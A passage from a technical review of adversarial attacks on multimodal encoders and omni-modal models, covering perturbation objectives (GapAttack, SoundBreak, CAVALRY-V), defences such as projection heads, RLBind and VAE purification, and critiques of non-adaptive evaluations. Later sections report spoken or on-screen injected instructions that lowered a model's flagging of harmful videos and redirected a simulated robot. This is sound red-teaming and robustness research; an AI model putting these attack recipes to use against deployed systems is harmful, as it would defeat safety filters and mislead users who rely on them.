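An attack that succeeds when the model picks from a list of labels can still fail when a model generates text. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) attacked ImageBind's image inputs with a large perturbation budget of 32/255. Once similarity to the target reached 0.5, the attack succeeded every time on classification but only 44% of the time on captioning. The captioning test was lenient, since a caption counted as a success if the target was among its ten closest classes out of 1,000. Raising the similarity from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered captioning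 success from 48% to 45%.

A likely reason is that image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions of the shared space, a separation known as the *modality gap*. A captioner trained on image vectors may do badly with an image vector that the attacker has pushed into the text region. GapAttack therefore maximises

$$\cos(z,t)+\lambda\,(t-z)\cdot\hat g$$

where $z$ is the altered image's vector, $t$ is the target's vector, and $\hat g$ is the direction from the average image vector towards the average of the other types of input. The second term keeps $z$ on the image side. Sawai and Zhou set $\lambda$ so that altered images lay, on average, as far along this direction as clean ones. At a similarity of 0.7, this raised captioning success from 45% to 56% and success with BindDiffusion from 81% to 90%.

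Results with sound also depend on the downstream system. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) repeated the illusion attack on CLAP, a family of encoders for sound and text. The altered clips strongly misled one captioning system that reuses an attacked encoder but had much less effect on four others, although two of those also contain an attacked encoder with unchanged weights. A tester should therefore attack the encoder but measure the result on the complete system.

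An attacker can also fool these encoders without having their weights, at least with images. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that illusions computed on an open version of CLIP with the same type of image network as ImageBind always worked on ImageBind, whose image encoder started from CLIP, while those computed on a CLIP with a different type of network never did. Illusions computed on both versions together succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% of the time on a partly trained copy of AudioCLIP, but they did not transfer to the finished AudioCLIP. An attack that relied only on queries reached 98% success on ImageBind, with an average of about 19,000 queries per image.

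### What a clean picture might add

Neither Liao and colleagues nor Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked the sound while a clean picture also contributed to the answer, but the measured similarities allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a user scales the sound and picture vectors to length 1, adds them, and compares the sum with each phrase. A clean photograph had an average similarity of 0.29 with its correct label and 0.09 with a random wrong one, so the picture gives the correct answer a lead of 0.20.

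With a budget of 0.05, the altered sound had a similarity of 0.78 to the target. Even if its similarity to the correct label stayed at the original 0.11, the target would lead by 0.67, and the picture would need more than three times the sound's weight to reverse that lead. With a budget of 0.01, the similarity to the target was only 0.28, so the target would lead by 0.17 and the picture would be just enough to reverse it.

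These are averages over photographs and sounds from unrelated datasets, and individual clips would vary a lot, but they suggest that a clean picture would make the attacker use a larger budget without preventing the attack. The experiment would be easy to run because the encoders keep the streams separate. For the stream-removal baseline, the tester leaves the sound vector out of the sum, so the result doesn't depend on how the model treats silence.

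### Projection heads that score higher under attack

Liao and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a *projection head*, a small network that corrects the encoder's output. They first train the head to reproduce the encoder's vectors for clean inputs, then train it on inputs altered by one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks at 8/255.

They compare three losses for the second stage. The first measures the distance between the head's output for the altered input and the clean vector. The second, cross-entropy, measures how well the altered input matches the correct class centre. The third, a contrastive loss, pulls inputs of the same class together and pushes other classes apart. The table gives UniBind's accuracy in percent on sounds and thermal images. The thermal images have only two classes, person and background.

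| Input and head | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no head | 70.6 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Sound, distance loss | 19.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 30.9 |
| Sound, cross-entropy | 40.1 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Thermal, no head | 72.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Thermal, cross-entropy | 74.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

With the distance loss, accuracy on sound was 19.5% on clean clips and 30.9% under the strongest attack. An attacker who wanted to cause errors would have done better to leave the clips alone. This can't happen with a worst-case attack. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the defended model classifies $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

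$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255} s(x+\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 2/255} s(x+\delta)\;\le\; s(x)$$

because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows, and both include no change at all. Accuracy should therefore never rise with the budget or exceed its clean level. An attack recomputed against the defended model could fail to find the worst change, but it could always fall back on the unaltered clip.

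The most likely explanation is that the test did not use an adaptive attack, which is recomputed with the defence included. Liao and colleagues define the attack on the frozen encoder and train the head on altered inputs generated in advance. They don't describe recomputing the test attacks through the head. If they didn't recompute them, the scores measure how well the head recognises attacks aimed at a different model.

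The thermal results fit this explanation well. Without the head, the attack at 8/255 left 0.2% of answers correct, so it pushed almost every image to the other class. A head that recognised altered images and swapped the two answers would score 99.8%, and the trained head scored 98.6%. A larger attack budget leaves a clearer trace in the vector, which would also explain why accuracy rises with the budget.

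Not every head shows this pattern. With the contrastive loss, accuracy on sound fell from 63.5% on clean clips to 15.1% at 8/255, but a score below the clean level doesn't prove that the attack was adaptive. The audio results also raise a separate concern. Liao and colleagues trained on the full ESC-50 dataset because it is small, so the heads may have been trained on some of the test clips.

An adaptive test would take little compute, because the head is a small network and gradients pass through it easily. If an attacker moves the barking dog's vector to the exact position of a real siren's vector, no head can tell the two apart, because it receives the same input in both cases. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder may not be enough when an attack badly corrupts its output.

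### Retraining the encoders with RLBind

*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) avoids that limit by changing LanguageBind's encoders. The first stage trains each encoder to keep the vector of an attacked input close to the original encoder's vector for the clean input. This resembles the first stage of hierarchical stabilization for speech encoders, but stabilizes only the final output. The second stage uses class labels, training the encoder to classify clean and attacked inputs correctly and to give both versions of an input the same similarity score for each class phrase.

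The benefit for sound depends strongly on the perturbation budget. On ESC-50, the version trained at 2/255 scored 41.3% under attack at that budget, compared with 19.5% for the original LanguageBind. Under attack at 4/255, it scored only 18.0%, compared with 14.3% for the original. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.5%. The gains for video were much larger. The version trained at 4/255 scored 32.6% under attack at that budget, compared with 0.1% for the original.

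Lu used a single PGD attack with automatic step sizes, which seems to have been weaker than AutoAttack. On the same dataset and at the same nominal budget of 4/255, the undefended LanguageBind kept 14.3% accuracy on sound in Lu's test but only 4.1% in Liao and colleagues' test. This difference of about ten points is larger than RLBind's gain at that budget, which was less than four points. The defended model also needs to be tested with the stronger attack to show how much of its accuracy survives.

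RLBind's thermal accuracy was suspiciously constant under attack. One version scored exactly 90% on clean images, at 2/255 and at 4/255, and the other scored exactly 85% in all three conditions. Lu tested at most ten images per class, so with two classes these scores are probably 18 and 17 correct answers out of 20. Either the attack had no net effect on accuracy or something went wrong with it.

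Lu doesn't discuss adaptive attacks or state whether the test perturbations were recomputed on the retrained encoders. The sound and video scores stay below the clean scores and fall as the budget grows, as they should under a recomputed attack, but perturbations carried over from the original model could produce the same pattern. An adaptive attack on this defence is ordinary PGD on the new weights, so a tester could settle the question without designing a new method.

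### Purification and majority voting

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, try to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the encoder. Their best version uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some random variation. The VAE produces ten versions of the input, each version passes through ImageBind and the downstream system, and the defense returns the most common answer. Rebuilding the image is meant to keep its visible content but remove the fine pattern the attacker computed.

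The defence was tested on ready-made illusions from Zhang, Jha and colleagues' study, with BindDiffusion as the downstream system. Without the defence, 62% of the generated pictures showed the attacker's target and none showed the correct object. With the defence, none showed the target and 43% showed the correct object, about the same as the 42% for clean images without a defence. Saving the image as a JPEG instead, which also discards fine detail, produced only 25% correct pictures.

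That main test wasn't adaptive, and an attack can be much more successful when it is adapted to the defence. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that JPEG compression reduced the success of their illusions on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When they added an approximation of JPEG to the attack's gradient calculation, success against the protected model rose to 88%. These JPEG-resistant illusions also weakened a detector that compares an image's vector with the vectors of slightly edited copies. The average similarity was 0.88 for clean images, 0.37 for ordinary illusions and 0.78 for JPEG-resistant ones, whose range overlapped with that of clean images.

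Akbarian and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test, in which the attacker computed gradients through the VAE. After 3,000 steps, none of the attacks had reached the required similarity of 0.8 with the target, and most were below 0.19. The threshold was strict, since successful attacks on the undefended system had averaged 0.52, but most of the adaptive attacks were well below that too. Elsewhere they say that the attacker in their setting can't optimise through the purifier, so it is unclear how central they consider this test.

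The failed attack is encouraging but inconclusive. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the VAE, which "disrupts the gradient flow", so the model may still be vulnerable. An attacker could run the image through the VAE as usual but compute the gradient as if the VAE had returned it unchanged, which is reasonable because the output closely resembles the input. The attacker could also average the gradient over several random reconstructions, or use an attack that relies only on queries. The experiments covered only images, so protecting a soundtrack this way would require a generative model for audio and new tests.

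## Testing omni-modal models with altered audio or video

The SoundBreak experiments by Hussain and colleagues are the most detailed test so far of omni-modal models under a computed change to the audio alone. Mixing the same ten-second sound into every clip's soundtrack, without changing the frames, lowered the accuracy of one such model, VideoLLaMA2, from 95.6% to 3.9%. The added sound had about four times the energy of the original soundtrack, so the attack was easy to notice.

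### Learning one sound for every clip

VideoLLaMA2 connects a CLIP-derived image encoder and the BEATs audio encoder to a 28-layer language model. Hussain and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, but with only two of their six objectives.

The universal perturbation lasts ten seconds and repeats from the start for longer clips. The software adds it to the waveform, divides the result by its peak and computes a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands. Gradients pass through all these steps, so the attacker gets a waveform that a loudspeaker could play.

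Training starts from the recording of ringing bells. For each training clip in turn, the attacker runs the model, computes the gradient of the chosen objective, adjusts the perturbation slightly and reduces any sample that exceeds the limit to that limit. Training normally stops after 150 passes through all the training clips (*epochs*), or earlier if ten in a row bring no improvement. A run takes 20 to 25 GPU hours, but adding the finished sound to a new clip takes almost no computation.

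Hussain and colleagues trained the attacks in the main comparison on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. They then tested the attacks on 2,000 questions from AVQA, 2,000 from Music-AVQA, which asks for short answers about musical performances, and the full validation set of AVSD. For AVSD, the model writes an open-ended description of a video filmed in someone's home. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, marks the description correct or incorrect by comparing it with human-written text about the video.

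### Six objectives and their sum

The output-likelihood objective lowers the probability of the correct answer, so the attacker needs to know that answer during training. The encoder objective doesn't need it. If $e_i(x_a)$ is the $i$-th of the $N$ vectors that the language model receives for the soundtrack $x_a$, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{enc}}(\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(e_i(x_a+\delta),\,e_i(x_a)\big)$$

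This is the average cosine similarity between the altered and clean versions of each vector. It is near 1 for a tiny perturbation and falls as the altered sound becomes less like the original. The hidden-state objective applies the same idea to the vectors inside every layer of the language model.

The other three objectives act on the model's attention. One lowers the total attention on visual tokens, and another raises the attention on audio tokens. The third, the random-attention objective, draws a random attention pattern at every step and pushes the model's pattern towards it.

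The combined objective adds all six terms with equal weights, but their influence differs because the attention totals run over many layers and tokens, while a cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1. Hussain and colleagues had to multiply gradients by factors from 0.00001 to 10,000 to keep training stable.

The table gives results for VideoLLaMA2. Success rates and accuracies are percentages, and the last column is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio.

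| Objective | Success, AVQA | Success, Music-AVQA | Success, AVSD | Accuracy under attack, AVQA | SI-SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output likelihood | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | 85.0 | −11.48 |
| Encoder | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | 11.0 | −1.77 |
| Vision attention | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | 92.0 | −1.02 |
| Audio attention | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 41.0 | 0.33 |
| Random attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 91.0 | 0.05 |
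| Hidden state | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 79.5 | 0.56 |
| Combined | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | 3.9 | −6.23 |

The rows for vision attention and random attention are internally inconsistent. With a clean accuracy of 95.6%, an attack success rate of 18.72% for vision attention means that 17.9% of all answers changed from right to wrong. Even if the attack also corrected every answer that was wrong before, accuracy could not exceed 82.1%, yet the reported figure is 92.0%. For random attention, the maximum is 83.5% and the reported figure is 91.0%. At least one number in each row must be wrong. The encoder and combined rows, which support the main claims, are consistent.

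Hussain and colleagues also restricted three of the objectives to some of the language model's layers. The table gives success rates on AVQA in percent.

| Objective | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–18 | Layers 19–28 | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio attention | 39.75 | 11.98 | 2.04 | 56.21 |
| Vision attention | 2.25 | 27.92 | 2.20 | 18.72 |
| Hidden state | 32.85 | 2.90 | 2.62 | 15.13 |

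Targeting the last ten layers helped the attacker very little. Raising attention to the sound worked best in the early layers, and lowering attention to the picture worked best in the middle ones. Optimising all layers together raised success substantially only for audio attention, although the paper draws this conclusion more generally. For vision attention, the middle layers alone worked better than the full set, and for hidden states, the first ten layers worked more than twice as well as the full set. An attack on all layers could in principle find the same perturbations, so these two searches probably settled on weaker ones.

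### Results on music and on free descriptions

The attacks transferred poorly between AVQA and Music-AVQA. The combined attack succeeded on 96.03% of the AVQA questions that the model had answered correctly, but on only 13.80% of those from Music-AVQA. In the opposite direction, Hussain and colleagues trained the encoder attack on Music-AVQA, and it succeeded 89.07% of the time there but only 2.30% of the time on AVQA.

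Differences in loudness can't easily explain both results. If the AVQA perturbation failed because loud music drowned it out, a perturbation strong enough to work on music should also have worked on the AVQA clips. More likely, each perturbation depends on features of the sounds it was trained with, or on the kind of question. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what kind of clip to expect, but not the exact clip.

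The high success rates on AVSD are harder to interpret. All seven attacks succeeded between 41% and 60% of the time, including those that barely affected AVQA. Perturbations trained on music, which changed about 2% of AVQA answers, also succeeded on 22% to 31% of AVSD descriptions. A small change in a long description can introduce a factual error that turns the verdict from correct to incorrect, so much of these rates may come from ordinary variation in the text. A tester could measure this effect by adding harmless noise and counting how often the verdict changes.

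### How loud the successful attacks were

The abstract describes attacks that succeed at low distortion, with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above 0 dB, but the most successful attacks don't meet both conditions. In the encoder attack, the noise has more energy than the signal. In the combined attack, it has 4.2 times the signal's energy, and the LPIPS is 0.14. Of the three objectives with an SI-SNR above 0 dB, audio attention had the highest success rate, at 56.21%.

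Even 0 dB, where noise and signal have equal energy, is a lenient threshold for calling distortion low. The audio-attention perturbation has over 900 times as much energy, relative to the signal, as Mousavi and colleagues allowed at 30 dB in their attacks on speech encoders. No listening test accompanies the figures. Hussain and colleagues say that starting from bells makes the finished perturbation sound more natural when played by itself, but a natural-sounding perturbation can still be easy to notice.

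The sample limits, from 0.3 to 1.0 of full scale, were correspondingly loose. A limit of 1.0 rules out almost nothing, since any ordinary recording would satisfy it. It also makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. If a question asks what is making the sound and the perturbation still resembles loud bells, "bells" may be a reasonable answer.

The encoder attack succeeded 49.2% of the time with a limit of 0.3, 51.89% with 0.7 and 73.51% with 1.0. Hussain and colleagues trained each of these until it stopped improving, which took 213, 265 and 209 epochs. The main run had at most 150 epochs but reached 89.12%, higher than any attack in this comparison. The paper doesn't give the main run's limit, so it's hard to attribute its lead of nearly 16 points over the 1.0 run to a difference in limits. The lead may come from other training settings or from the random variation that led them to fix their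 seeds.

The combined attack did about seven points better than the encoder attack, but it used 2.8 times as much noise energy. The two weren't compared at the same loudness, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from adding the other five objectives.

The version of the paper published at the ACL conference adds a fourth model and a simulation of room acoustics. To simulate playing a waveform in a room, Hussain and colleagues combine it with a room impulse response, which describes how the room echoes a very short click. The abstract reports that the perturbations "remain effective" under these conditions, but gives no success rate and doesn't name the fourth model.

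The earlier version lists echo, background noise, the frequency response of loudspeakers and microphones, and lossy compression as obstacles. Timing may be another, because the perturbation in the digital experiments always begins at the first sample of the clip, and an attacker with a loudspeaker can't control when the device starts listening. A tester can check whether timing matters by starting the perturbation at random points.

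### What an accuracy of 3.9% means

The experiments do not include silence, random noise at matched loudness, or the original bell recording at the same level, all of which would be easy to add. Without these controls, the fall from 95.6% to 3.9% shows the overall effect of the altered sound, but not how much of that effect comes from the optimisation.

Two of the existing results provide a rough substitute. The output-likelihood perturbation was by far the loudest, with about 14 times the energy of the soundtrack, but the model still answered 85.0% of AVQA questions correctly. With the much quieter encoder perturbation, it answered only 11.0% correctly. The perturbations trained on music were also ineffective on AVQA, although the paper doesn't report their loudness. So loudness alone is very unlikely to explain the main result.

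The 85.0% also gives a rough idea of what the silence baseline might be. With that much noise over the soundtrack, the model must have relied mostly on the picture, the question or traces of the original sound, so it probably could have answered far more than 3.9% of the questions with no sound. In terms of the earlier 100-clip example, the altered sound seems to override the model's other evidence rather than just deprive it of useful audio.

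AVQA's questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, far above 3.9%. Either the altered sound steers the model toward wrong options, or it disrupts the output so badly that the answer matches none of the options. The success rate counts both as failures, and Hussain and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers.

Using one perturbation for all clips gives some reason to suspect disrupted output, because a fixed sound carries no information about which option is correct. A model that always chose the second option would still be right about a quarter of the time, and one that chose whichever option best fitted the sound of bells would probably also be right fairly often by chance. For accuracy to fall to 3.9%, the model must avoid the correct option or give an answer that isn't one of the options. The encoder objective could cause some avoidance, since it moves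 each clip's sound away from that clip's clean version, but this is speculative.

A tester can settle the question by saving the raw answers. The share of answers that match no option measures disruption, and a count of how often the model picks each option would show whether it has a fixed preference. The tester can also score whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability. If accuracy then rises to about 25%, the attack mainly stops the model from producing a usable answer, but if it stays near 4%, the attack misleads the model.

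### Confidence on wrong answers

The model's confidence can't distinguish these cases. Hussain and colleagues define it as

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th of the $m$ tokens that the model writes. On AVQA, the average was 0.93 for clean clips and 0.85 under the combined attack. A confident wrong choice would give a high value, but so would a meaningless phrase that the model repeats with near certainty.

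They conclude that monitoring the model's uncertainty would be a poor way to detect the attack. The averages support this only in part. They cover successful attacks alone and don't show the spread, so a confidence threshold might still catch a useful share of altered clips. The audio-attention attack lowered average confidence much further, from 0.935 to 0.712. On AVSD the change was never more than 0.01 in either direction. (The Music-AVQA figures are ambiguous, because the labels on two columns imply that confidence rose under attack, while the column of differences implies that it fell.)

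High confidence isn't peculiar to computed attacks either. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports overconfidence in omni-modal models when coarse corruptions make their inputs conflict.

A fair test of a detector would run it on a mix of clean and altered clips, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags, say, 5% of the clean ones, and report how many altered clips it catches. An adaptive version of the attack would add a penalty for low confidence to its objective.

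### Weak attacks and the Qwen models

The Qwen models look far more robust than VideoLLaMA2. When Hussain and colleagues computed the output-likelihood attack using each model's own weights, it succeeded on 5.10% of Qwen2.5-Omni's correct answers and 4.40% of Qwen3-Omni's. But even on VideoLLaMA2 alone, the same objective produced very different results depending on the length of training and the number of clips.

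| Training clips | Updates | Passes through the clips | Success on VideoLLaMA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 121 | 36.76 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | 64.07 |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 372 | 87.00 |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 10.27 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 78.82 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 93.15 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 1.93 |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 20 | 73.64 |

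For any given number of clips, the attack succeeded more often with more updates. With 10,000 clips, it succeeded against VideoLLaMA2 only 2.16% of the time after 10 training passes, which would have made the model look robust, but 78.82% of the time after 20.

Training length only partly explains the results. The run with 2,000 clips had 300,000 updates but succeeded only 10.27% of the time, well below the run with 1,000 clips and 200,000 updates. Hussain and colleagues don't explain this exception, although they use the 10.27% figure in their main comparison of objectives. The best output-likelihood run succeeded 93.15% of the time, compared with 89.12% for the encoder attack. The claim that encoder attacks dominate therefore rests partly on an unusually poor output-likelihood run.

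The 5.10% and 4.40% for the Qwen models could come from similarly poor runs. The Qwen experiments also used a mixture of precisions that included 16-bit numbers to save memory, while VideoLLaMA2 ran in full 32-bit precision to keep the gradients stable. Rounding errors may have weakened the attack, and the training code replaced any invalid gradients with zero. Repeating a short Qwen run in full precision would show whether precision matters.

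The encoder attack was also weak on the newer model. It lowered the similarity between clean and altered vectors to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2, but only to 0.74 on Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.93 on Qwen3-Omni. The limit on changes to the samples was so loose that an attacker should be able to drown out most ordinary sounds. An encoder that hardly reacted to that would be of little use, so very stable features seem an unlikely explanation. The search may have failed, or the vectors may all share a large common component that keeps any two of them similar. Comparing the vectors of unrelated clean clips would test the second possibility. The paper gives no success rates for encoder attacks on the Qwen models, so it doesn't show whether the attacks changed their answers.

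To make a low figure for Qwen3-Omni convincing, a tester would have to raise the number of updates until the success rate levelled off, repeat the attack with several seeds, and add clip-specific attacks. A clip-specific attack has an easier task than a universal one, because it needs to change only one answer. If it also failed at these budgets, the case for robustness would be much stronger. (Perturbations carried over from other models were weak as well, but transfer is a separate question.)

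### Attacks on the video alone

A search found no examples of the reverse experiment, a white-box attack on the frames of an omni-modal model that also receives clean sound. The nearest result is a transfer attack, *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a generator network to produce perturbations so that the attacker doesn't have to optimise each video separately. The generator receives the frames and changes each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the common limit of 8/255.

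The generator learns by attacking InternVL-2.5-1B, a small model that takes images and text. Its training maximises

$$0.1\,L_{\text{text}}+20\,L_{\text{vis}}+10\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the source model's loss on the correct answer, and $L_{\text{vis}}$ measures how far its visual features move. $L_{\text{aux}}$ measures the same movement in an adversarially trained image network, whose smoother features should make the perturbation more likely to transfer. Training began with a collection of 400 million captioned images, continued with questions about images, and finished with video.

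Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the generator on MMBench-Video, which contains videos of 30 seconds to 6 minutes. A language model marks each answer on a scale from 0 to 3. The average score of the omni-modal model MiniCPM-o 2.6 fell from 1.72 to 1.59 (about 8%), and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 1.59 to 1.39 (about 13%). The 44.4% improvement reported for MiniCPM-o compares its fall of 0.13 with a fall of 0.09 under the best earlier attack, so it does not measure the share of answers that changed.

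The attack lowered MiniCPM-o's score more in perception (from 1.79 to 1.63) than in reasoning (from 1.60 to 1.55). In one example, the attacked frames made a model mistake a Mercedes for a Fiat, but they didn't affect its answer to a question about non-Newtonian fluids because it could answer from general knowledge. This is a good reason to run the questions without any video. The evaluation also lacks scores under random noise at 16/255, so some of the loss may come from degraded image quality.

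The input in this experiment is described as sampled frames and a question, with no mention of a soundtrack. The results therefore measure how two omni-modal models handle visual input and don't show whether clean sound would have helped.

Frame sampling complicates video attacks because a model usually processes only some of the frames and the attacker may not know which, so the generator alters all of them. *VidDoS* (2026), which attacks the availability of video language models, argues that sampling and averaging over frames dilute faint noise spread across the picture. Its main attack instead replaces a small patch of each frame. A patch can be more effective, but it is visible, and it is limited by its area rather than by how much each pixel changes.

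*VMDT* (2025) contains 1,523 pairs of clean and perturbed videos with multiple-choice questions, which could be used for a simple transfer test. The perturbations were computed on three video language models. A tester could give an omni-modal model each pair twice, once with the original soundtrack, where one exists, and once without it. If perturbing the video reduces accuracy less when the soundtrack is present, the clean sound is helping. Every perturbed video fooled at least one of the three source models, so a high success rate is expected on those models, but the videos may not fool a new one.

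### Newer models and misleading speech

Tests on the newest models have mostly used ordinary or misleading content instead of computed perturbations. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), for example, damages text, picture and sound at four levels of severity while keeping all three present. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, come closer to an attack. They either add synthetic speech that states a wrong answer or write the wrong answer on the frames, leaving the other stream unchanged. Their method requires no gradients, so it also works on models available only through an online interface.

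The table gives results in percent on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. The last three columns give the share of all answers that match the wrong option the attacker chose, which is a different measure from the success rate in SoundBreak.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, speech added | Wrong option chosen, clean | Wrong option chosen, speech | Wrong option chosen, on-screen text |
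|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.7 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 60.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 55.7 | 24.9 | 14.4 | 61.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.3 | 37.2 | 9.5 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 | 51.7 | 10.0 | 32.2 | 41.0 |

This experiment includes the controls that SoundBreak lacks. On Qwen2.5-Omni, random noise changed accuracy by a third of a percentage point and unrelated speech by less than half a point, while speech that recited the wrong option lowered it by 28.8 points. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) also includes a noise control. Its universal perturbations made a model produce a chosen command 72.8% to 92.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.00% for random noise. That control was easy to pass because random noise is very unlikely to make a model produce one specific sentence. A noise control is more informative in an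 untargeted test such as SoundBreak, where any wrong answer counts.

Given the speech results, the 4.40% for Qwen3-Omni is weak evidence of general robustness to altered sound. A plain voice changed many of its answers, and SoundBreak's limits are loose enough to allow a voice. The speech attack uses a different spoken answer for each question, which a universal perturbation can't do. But even speech that named only a letter, such as "The answer is B", lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 5.9 points, or roughly 12% of its correct answers. A universal version would name the same letter every time and would sometimes be right, so it would do somewhat less damage. The effect might still be larger than the 5.10% from the computed attack, although the two tests used different questions.

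The newer Gemini models were less affected when the speech merely named an object. On the visual questions in MMA-Bench, where each question concerns either the sound or the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 97.0%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 76.7% to 63.8%. The larger effect on WorldSense may come partly from the models treating a spoken answer as a hint or an instruction, rather than from mishearing the scene. PandaGPT, an older model built on ImageBind, was hardly affected, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its poor understanding of speech.

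Quiet speech was much less effective. At the lowest volume, 16 listeners missed the added voice in 77.3% of ratings, and Qwen2.5-Omni chose the attacker's option 21.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% when the voice was muted. At the standard volume, the model chose that option 54.7% of the time, and the listeners noticed the voice every time. As in SoundBreak, the large effects came from sounds that would be easy to notice.

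An attack that people could hear can still do harm when nobody is listening to the audio. When Chen and Ghadiyaram added a spoken sentence calling the video safe, the share of harmful videos that Qwen2.5-Omni flagged fell from 26.2% to 8.0%. In a simulated robot task, a competing spoken instruction made the model choose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials, and in 140 when matching text also appeared in the camera image. Adding an unrelated sentence, "The lights are on", did not change the number of correct choices, which was 180 with no added speech.

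Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on videos with misleading speech helped only a little, lowering the share of WorldSense questions on which it chose the attacker's option from 60.6% to 52.0%. Fine-tuning on clean videos lowered the rate to 58.3%, so exposure to the attack accounts for about six of the nearly nine points. A written reminder to ignore instructions embedded in the video lowered it to 58.8%.

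## How reliance on sound or picture shapes the result

A model whose answers don't depend on the soundtrack passes any test of robustness to altered sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite comes close to this. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) tested it and other models on MMA-Bench, whose 658 original clips each show the source of one clear sound. Each clip also has a second version with an unrelated soundtrack, such as barking over a picture of a church bell. Each model classified the picture and the sound in answer to separate questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

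| Model | Picture question, original sound | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, original sound | Sound question, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned on original and swapped clips | 94.7 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 |

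Flash-Lite looks almost perfectly robust if only the picture questions are counted. Its scores on the sound questions fell sharply, which suggests that it had mostly based its answers about the sound on the picture. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni has nearly the same picture scores but also classified most of the swapped sounds correctly. A test of an audio attack therefore needs some questions about the sound, and a run with swapped soundtracks to check that the model's answers depend on the audio.

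### Swapping a stream and removing it

Replacing the soundtrack with silence tests whether a model needs the sound, not whether it uses it. In Chen and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 46.6% of the sound questions correctly with the original soundtrack and 54.4% with silence, though their text gives 46.6% for silence. The model also classified 25.2% of the swapped-in sounds correctly, far more than it could by guessing among 49 classes, and the picture gave it no help. It therefore does get information from the soundtrack, which a tester who looked only at the silence result could miss.

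A single swap has a weakness too, because the effect of a new soundtrack may depend on the picture it accompanies. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, take two clips that share a question but have different answers, and combine each picture with each sound. If $m_{uv}$ is the model's preference for the first clip's answer, in log-probability, given picture $u$ and sound $v$, the average effects of sound and picture are

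$$E_A=\tfrac12\big[(m_{11}-m_{12})+(m_{21}-m_{22})\big],\qquad E_V=\tfrac12\big[(m_{11}-m_{21})+(m_{12}-m_{22})\big]$$

The *Shortcut Index* is the picture's share of the influence on the answer, $|E_V|/(|E_A|+|E_V|)$. It should be zero for a question about the sound, such as "Is there a cello sound?". For HumanOmniV2, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with further training, it was 0.50, so the picture influenced the answer as much as the sound did.

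### Sounds that are missing from the captions

Selvakumar and colleagues investigated where Qwen2.5-Omni loses information about the sound. They took 500 clips from AudioCaps, a set of YouTube videos with human-written descriptions of the sounds, and replaced the soundtracks of half of them with ones chosen to match the picture as little as possible. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model described the picture and sound of each clip, and another language model scored how faithfully each description reported the sound. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. They averaged 60% on the original clips and 23% on the swapped ones.

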